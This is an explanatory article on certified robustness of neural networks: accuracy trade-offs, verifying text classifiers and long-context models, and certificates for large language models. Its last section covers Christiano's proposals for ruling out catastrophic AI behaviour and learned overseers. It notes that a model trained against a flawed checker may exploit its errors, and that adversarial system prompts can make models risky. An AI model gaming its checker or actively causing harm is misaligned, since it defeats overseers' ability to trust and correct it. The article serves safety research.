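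Training for provable robustness reduces accuracy less at smaller radii. At 2/255, De Palma's best certifiable networks were about 7 points less accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained teacher. In the toy network, the difference between the true lowest margin and the IBP bound is 2wε, so it also shrinks with the radius.

On TinyImageNet, the heaviest IBP weights that Melis and colleagues tried lowered clean accuracy without raising certified accuracy, which also suggests that a loose bound can push training too far.

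### A case where robustness must cost accuracy

For some data, a robust classifier has to be less accurate even if nobody asks for a proof. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave a simple example. Each input has a class y, which is 1 or −1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

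Suppose the class y is 1 or −1. One strong feature, also 1 or −1, equals y 95% of the time, and 900 independent weak features are each normally distributed with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so its sign gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the classifier that uses their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is correct 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.2 cannot turn 1 into −1.

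No classifier can have both advantages. After the attack, an input of class 1 with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unattacked input of class −1 with a wrong strong feature. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. In general, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits accuracy under attack to 19%, and more data would not raise that limit. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) makes this point and gives a variation in which the best possible classifier reaches 94.4% accuracy, while a robust one reaches 88.0% with or without an attack.

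Mangal and colleagues object that the example violates an assumption behind robustness, that the correct answer stays the same near an input. In the example, natural inputs of different classes can be arbitrarily close together or even identical. The theorem is correct, but it applies to photographs only to the extent that their classes overlap in the same way.

### How far apart real classes are

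*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in four image datasets and found them much larger than the usual perturbation radii. It also proved that separation makes a robust and accurate classifier possible. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. For each class j, let

f_j(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class j)/r,

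and choose the class with the smallest value. At an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the image by a distance t changes each value by at most t/r. The value for class y is then at most t/r and the others are at least 2 − t/r, so the answer stays correct for every t below r.

The formula requires the distance to every possible image of each class, but a developer has only the training images. The paper also describes building networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets, to show that such networks exist rather than to provide a way to learn them.

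Mangal and colleagues conclude that accuracy, robustness and quick certification need not conflict. They cite a 2023 result by Leino that for any separated data there is an ideal function whose Lipschitz certificate is exact at every point. In the three-point example, which IBP could not handle completely, 1 − |x| is such a function. Its value at each point is 1 or −1 and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the certified radius is 1, the full distance to the boundary. However, the constant is usually estimated by multiplying the layers' constants, and this estimate can be too high. If a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the estimate is 2 and the certified radius falls to 0.5.

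Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal function also needs a larger network than a boundary that is merely robust, and it may be hard to learn even though it exists. Their conclusion also depends on the classes being separated. They accept that some trade-off is unavoidable otherwise.

### Robust learning can need more data

A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning. Their proof uses two classes with normally distributed inputs. In a simple version, each input has 10,000 numbers. Within a class, each number has a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 5, and all the means change sign between the two classes.

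One way to train a linear classifier is to reverse the signs of the training examples from one class, average all the examples, and use the average as the weights. With one training example, this classifier is correct on more than 99.9% of new inputs, but its accuracy drops to almost zero if an attacker can change every number in an input by 0.5. With nine examples, its accuracy under the same attack is about 99%.

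The difference comes from noise in the weights. An attacker who can change each number by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights largely cancels out on an ordinary input, but the attacker can exploit every noisy weight at once. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require more examples with any learning method, not only averaging. When the noise grows with the fourth root of the number of inputs d, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d.

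*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a more extreme case. One number in each input has the sign of the correct class, so a linear classifier can easily learn to be 100% accurate. If a perturbation can reverse that sign, a robust classifier has to use the other numbers, which are all 1 or −1. The class can be any function of them, so knowing the labels of some combinations doesn't help predict the others. With 30 such numbers there are more than a billion combinations, and 50,000 training examples would cover less than 0.005% of them. Although a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists, no realistic amount of data would be enough to learn it.

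Real images have more structure than this, and the paper cites people's ability to recognise them despite small perturbations as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. The theorems do not predict how many images CIFAR-10 would need. The best evidence for CIFAR-10 comes from Wu and colleagues, who added generated images to adversarial training and raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by about 17 points each. More data should not have improved both so much if robustness and accuracy were in direct conflict at 8/255.

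### Larger networks and better optimisation

Mangal and colleagues cite several theoretical and experimental studies in which robust networks needed more capacity than ordinary ones. Bartoldson and colleagues predict 90% robust accuracy for CIFAR-10, close to the human score on attacked images, and scaling up may stop helping near that level.

This 90% is the highest sensible target, though higher scores are mathematically possible. If the images in the dataset are far enough apart, a classifier could keep the original label throughout the ball around every image and score 100%. But people would no longer agree with that label for about one attacked image in ten, so a network that scored well above 90% would probably be ignoring changes that matter to people.

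How much better optimisation helps depends on the perturbation radius. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the training methods equally, they got clear gains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. IBP did better when training spent more time on the ordinary loss than in earlier work. At 8/255, their search often did not beat the best published certified accuracy, though it found networks with similar certified accuracy and higher clean accuracy.

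Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap at 8/255, at least for the standard seven-layer network. The search did not include much larger networks trained on millions of generated images, which might do better. SortNet's higher certified accuracy at this radius suggests that part of the limit comes from combining ReLU networks with IBP.

### How much of the gap each cause explains

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinary network's clean accuracy is about 40 points higher than a certified one's. About 17 of those points are the gap between the ordinary network and De Palma's adversarially trained teacher. Most of that 17-point gap seems to come from limited data and network size, since Wu and colleagues' largest network has a clean accuracy of 95.76%. An ordinary network with the same size and data might be even more accurate, so an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness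 could account for a few points, but probably not many.

The other 23 points are the gap between the teacher and De Palma's certifiable student, so they are lost in making the network provable. Current evidence can't separate two possible causes of this loss. There may be no network of this size that is both accurate and provable with IBP, or such networks may exist but be hard to find by training. A larger network might also be able to combine an accurate boundary with tight bounds, as the three-point example does when k increases.

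For robust accuracy, the shares are very different. The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack is 48 points below a target of 90%, and the student's certified accuracy is only about 6 points lower than the teacher's. Wu and colleagues recover 33 of the 48 points with more data, a larger network and a different design, but without certificates. Most of the shortfall in robust accuracy would therefore exist even if requiring proofs did not reduce accuracy.

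We cannot simply add up these shares, because the causes may affect one another. If tight interval bounds require very large networks, the effect of limited capacity will look like an effect of the proof method, and if IBP makes extra data less useful, accuracy lost to the proof method will look like the result of too little data. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train certifiable and adversarially trained networks of the same large size on the same generated images, then repeat the comparison with a tighter relaxation. If the 23-point gap in clean accuracy shrank as the networks and datasets grew, the main obstacle would be scale. If the gap stayed the same with IBP but shrank with the tighter relaxation, the main obstacle would be the proof method.

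## Do these checks work for language models and for failures beyond small perturbations?

Verifiers can prove that small text classifiers are robust, but the guarantees for large language models are much narrower. Some cover a majority vote over altered versions of a prompt, and others cover the possible responses to one fixed prompt. None shows that a model behaves acceptably on every input. Such a proof is difficult because the models are large and because it would need an exact definition of acceptable behaviour, which nobody has written down.

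### From pixels to words

Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel brightness can. Researchers therefore replace the norm ball with a set of allowed changes, for example by letting an attacker swap each word for any of its listed synonyms. If every word has eight synonyms, a 100-word review has 9¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10⁹⁵.

A verifier can check all of these at once because a language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding. At each position, the verifier takes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. Interval or linear bounds then work as they do for images. The boxes contain every combination of synonyms, but also many points that aren't the embedding of any word, so a proof can fail because of an input that no text could produce.

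Replacing a word with a listed synonym must also leave the correct answer unchanged. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, cite a case where changing "good" to "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier that kept its answer when the correct one changed would be wrong, like the image classifiers that ignored a real change of digit.

### Boxes around whole sentences

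Other methods represent a whole sentence as a single embedding. The safeNLP benchmark, part of the annual verification competition, uses this approach for two classifiers. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A chatbot could use these classifiers as filters, for instance to ensure that it discloses that it is not human. Kaulen and colleagues note that EU legislation requires this disclosure.

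The language model Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into an embedding, which has 30 numbers in this benchmark. A classifier with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and only 4,226 parameters then classifies the embedding. For each sentence, the designers generated versions with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing, and drew the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that every point in the box gets the correct class. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which has about 22 million parameters and determines where each sentence's embedding lies.

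Suppose a sentence has the two-dimensional embedding (0, 0) and its altered versions have (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2). The smallest box containing all three is the square from 0 to 0.2 in both directions. Its corner at (0.2, 0) may match no sentence, or one with a different meaning. A paraphrase at (0.3, 0.3) lies outside the box, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. They reduce it by rotating the boxes to follow the data, which here would give a thin strip along the diagonal.

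They also measured the gap by generating 11,209 altered versions of the medical questions and counting how many fell inside any of the boxes. The table compares three kinds of region for a classifier without robust training, checked with the verifier ERAN.

| Region around each question | Regions proved robust | Altered questions inside a region |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
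| Cube with ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around generated rewordings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes were proved robust most often, but they contained only 10 of the 11,209 altered questions. Boxes around rewordings are a better compromise. When the model was trained on attacked points inside these boxes and verified with α,β-CROWN, the share of boxes proved robust rose to 88.41%, though more than 70% of the altered questions were still outside every box.

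These coverage figures overstate what was verified, because they include boxes that the verifier could not prove robust. For the robot questions, boxes based on word changes contained 47.67% of the altered versions, but ERAN proved only 1.80% of the boxes robust, and the exact verifier Marabou proved 11.69%. The same kinds of automatic change also produced both the test sentences and the boxes, and real users may phrase their questions less predictably.

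A box can also contain a sentence from the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues asked a chatbot to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence is inside a verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to treat it as a question about the chatbot's identity. In a filter that blocks dangerous questions, such an error merely blocks a harmless question if the verified class is "dangerous", but if the verified class is "safe", it could let a dangerous question through even though the proof is valid.

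### How bounds behave over long texts

Long texts create another problem because a small error in the bounds can grow with every token. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, tested this on models that read one token at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size set of numbers called the state. Each model had two layers of width 64 and classified film reviews of up to 512 tokens as positive or negative. Xie and Alanwar changed the embedding of a single token and measured how the largest radius at which they could certify the prediction varied with that token's distance from the end.

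The results depended on how the model updates its state. In LSTM and GRU networks, two older designs, the median radius from interval bounds was largest for the token nearest the end and fell to at most 0.012% of that value within 16 tokens. At distances of 128 tokens or more, interval bounds certified nothing. In Mamba, a newer design, the radius was 10 to 18 times as large at a distance of 1,024 tokens as at a distance of 1, because a distant token has less influence on the answer.

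Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1 and then adds new input. An interval from −1 to 1 multiplied by 0.8 becomes exactly −0.8 to 0.8, so repeating the step adds no looseness. Other models mix or rotate the numbers. Xie and Alanwar give the example

h₁′ = 0.6(h₁ + h₂), h₂′ = 0.6(h₂ − h₁).

This step rotates the point (h₁, h₂) by 45 degrees and moves it about 15% closer to zero. But if h₁ and h₂ each range from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives −1.2 to 1.2 for both new values. After ten steps, the intervals are about six times as wide as at the start, although every point is about a fifth as far from zero.

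A shape that suits the update avoids this growth. A disk stays a disk when it rotates, so in this example its radius shrinks by 15% at each step. In two trained models that rotate their state, intervals overstated the effect of tiny perturbations by a factor of around 10⁶⁵. Disks were still loose, but their factor stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every context length.

Linear bounds and zonotopes worked better for LSTM and GRU networks. A zonotope is a shape with sloping sides that represents how several numbers vary together. Its precision depends on a budget, the number of terms the verifier keeps. With a budget of 2,048, zonotopes kept at least a tenth of the initial radius on most documents up to 128 tokens for the GRU and 512 for the LSTM. In a smaller test, larger budgets extended this range to as many as 1,024 tokens, the longest distance tested. CROWN's linear bounds kept at least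 a tenth of the initial radius on every document tested at 64 tokens, where intervals certified nothing, but each bound took almost three minutes to compute.

Bounds that don't grow with length may still be too loose to certify anything useful. When every word could change to a synonym, none of the ordinarily trained models received a certificate. Xie and Alanwar therefore included the bounds in the training loss. Their best model had an accuracy of 83.7% on unperturbed documents and a certificate for 72.2% of documents. These certificates held however many copies of a given passage, with perturbed words, came before the document. Training only on short texts can miss a risk, because the effect of perturbations may accumulate so slowly that it becomes large only in texts longer than those used in training.

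### Certificates for large language models

The models in those experiments are tiny by current standards. Among the earlier text verifiers based on guaranteed bounds that Casadio and colleagues list, the largest networks have about a million parameters. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input, has been used on models with up to about a billion parameters, with 5,000 to 30,000 samples per certificate.

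Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, adapt smoothing to large language models that choose from a fixed set of answers. They keep s of a text's n words at random, replace the rest with similar words, and take a vote over many such versions. If an attacker changes d words, the share of the vote for any answer moves by at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Δ is the probability that at least one changed word is among those kept. For a text of ten words with two kept, changing two words gives Δ = 0.38. If there are two possible answers and one has 90% of the vote, it keeps at least 52%. With three changed words, Δ is 0.53 and the guarantee fails.

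This argument assumes that a changed word has no effect unless it is kept. But Wang and colleagues replace each word that isn't kept with a synonym, so a changed word can still influence its replacement, and the bound does not follow from this argument alone. To save computation, they also shorten each text to the words that a language model ranks as most important. The certified number of changes applies to this shortened text, and a change to the full text could alter which words remain.

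A weaker guarantee may be enough when nobody is trying to mislead the model. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. These changes can shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction. Correcting the shift, which required no retraining, increased the number of examples that received a certificate. The paper leaves long generated answers to future work.

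Generated text is harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes this problem for attacks on the training data. An existing defence for classifiers splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote, so one bad training example can change only one vote. If 70 of 100 models choose one class and 30 choose another, 19 bad examples can reduce the majority only to 51 to 49. But in a generated sentence, the certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged. If an attacker changes the third token, the certificates for all later tokens no longer apply. The paper therefore defines a stable response as one in which no token changes. This can be stricter than necessary, since two different sentences may be equally acceptable.

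*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the prompt and examines the possible responses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so it may give a harmful answer only occasionally, and a few samples can easily miss it. BEAVER calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a response passes a given check, such as a test for private data or insecure code.

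The method builds a tree of possible responses. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved response. If that response is unfinished, one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is complete, the checker accepts or rejects it. Suppose accepted responses have a total probability of 0.70 and rejected ones 0.12. The remaining 0.18 belongs to unresolved responses, so the true probability of passing is between 0.70 and 0.88. The prompt is provably risky if a developer requires at least 0.9, but the search has to continue if the requirement is 0.8.

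Suppose a prompt counts as safe only if the model's accepted responses have a total probability of at least 0.9. A verifier can prove the prompt risky by finding rejected responses whose probabilities add up to just over 0.1, but to prove it safe, it must find accepted responses that add up to at least 0.9. Proving safety can take a very long search because each long response is improbable. If the model chooses each of 100 tokens with probability 0.9, the full response has a probability of only about 0.00003.

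Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did, with fewer passes. They also checked a random sample of adversarial system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's request. For every model and task, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky.

The table compares these guarantees.

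| Method | What it guarantees | Model size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on safeNLP | One class throughout a box of sentence embeddings | 4,226 parameters, without the embedding model | Up to 20 seconds per box |
| Bounds by Xie and Alanwar | One class for a text with perturbed words | Two layers of width 64 | Under a second to three minutes |
| Smoothing for text | A stable majority vote, with a stated error probability | About a billion parameters in earlier work | 5,000 to 30,000 samples |
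| BEAVER | Limits on how often responses to one prompt pass a check | 4 to 70 billion parameters | One pass for each partial response extended |

BEAVER handles by far the largest models, but it does not prove robustness to changes in the prompt, so each new wording requires a new calculation. Its result also depends on the checker, which may itself be a language model. If the checker accepts a harmful response, BEAVER counts it as safe.

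### Proving that a model never behaves unacceptably

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked the much broader question of how developers could ensure that a model never fails catastrophically, even on inputs unlike its training data. He focused on cases where a model uses its abilities to actively cause harm, rather than simply making a mistake. He wanted a model that never gives an output that an overseer, ideally one more capable than the model, would judge catastrophically bad.

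Testing gives only limited assurance of this. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops Christiano's ideas, considers a model that has behaved acceptably in n training steps. Suppose each step has the same unknown chance of failure, and every value of that chance was equally likely at the start. The probability of at least one failure in the next m steps is then

m/(n + m + 1).

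After a million acceptable steps, this is about 1% for the next 10,000 steps and 50% for the next million. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same after training.

Christiano discussed three ways to do better: training on failures that an adversary finds, examining the model's internal workings, and verification. He saw two obstacles to verification. The first is the model's complexity, which he thought might be manageable if developers train the model to be easy to verify and choose a property that it satisfies with room to spare. Certified training does this for image classifiers. The second is the specification, the exact statement of what the verifier must prove.

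Critics in the discussion of his proposal considered the second obstacle decisive. Local robustness can be specified in one line, because it requires only that the class stay the same. A specification of acceptable behaviour would have to cover any response in any situation, and nobody knows how to write one. One critic added that verifiers normally rely on evaluating the property quickly and as often as needed, whereas careful judgement by an overseer takes a lot of time and effort. Another participant replied that this might be tolerable if acceptable behaviour is much easier to achieve than the task the model is learning.

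Christiano had anticipated the problem and suggested learning the specification. Developers would train a model to predict the overseer's judgement and use it as the standard for the proof. This model could be slow and thorough, because it would not have to run once the system is in use. To make it trustworthy, he proposed starting with a simple process that people already trust, combining many uses of it into a more capable overseer, and repeating this with verification at each stage. He acknowledged that the first stage still needs a trusted model, perhaps one limited to a narrow range of questions.

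*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives two requirements for a learned standard of acceptable behaviour. The standard has to be strict enough that a model which always meets it, and performs well on average, is good enough to use. It also has to be easy enough to meet that it does not make a hard task much harder. A model that makes an honest mistake or does nothing useful would still meet the standard.

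When searching for failures, the adversary may describe a situation instead of producing a complete input. Some situations are easy to recognise but impossible to create in advance, such as a text that reports a future discovery. The checker estimates how likely the situation is and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. Like a relaxation in ordinary verification, this covers more than the inputs anyone could test, but it can raise false alarms about situations that never occur.

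With a learned specification, a proof shows only that the model satisfies the checker. If the checker wrongly accepts a harmful action, a model that takes that action can still pass, and training a model until it passes may favour actions that exploit such errors. The checker also has to estimate behaviour in situations that nobody can reproduce. In this proposal, the checker is built from the model being examined, with human help, so it could share the model's faults. An older, trusted version of the model could do the checking instead, but it might fail to understand a more capable successor.

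More recent work replaces the proof with an estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimator would work from the model's internal mechanisms and would have to stay accurate under adversarial pressure. Developers would not need to prove that failure is impossible, but they would still have to define which outcomes count as a catastrophe.
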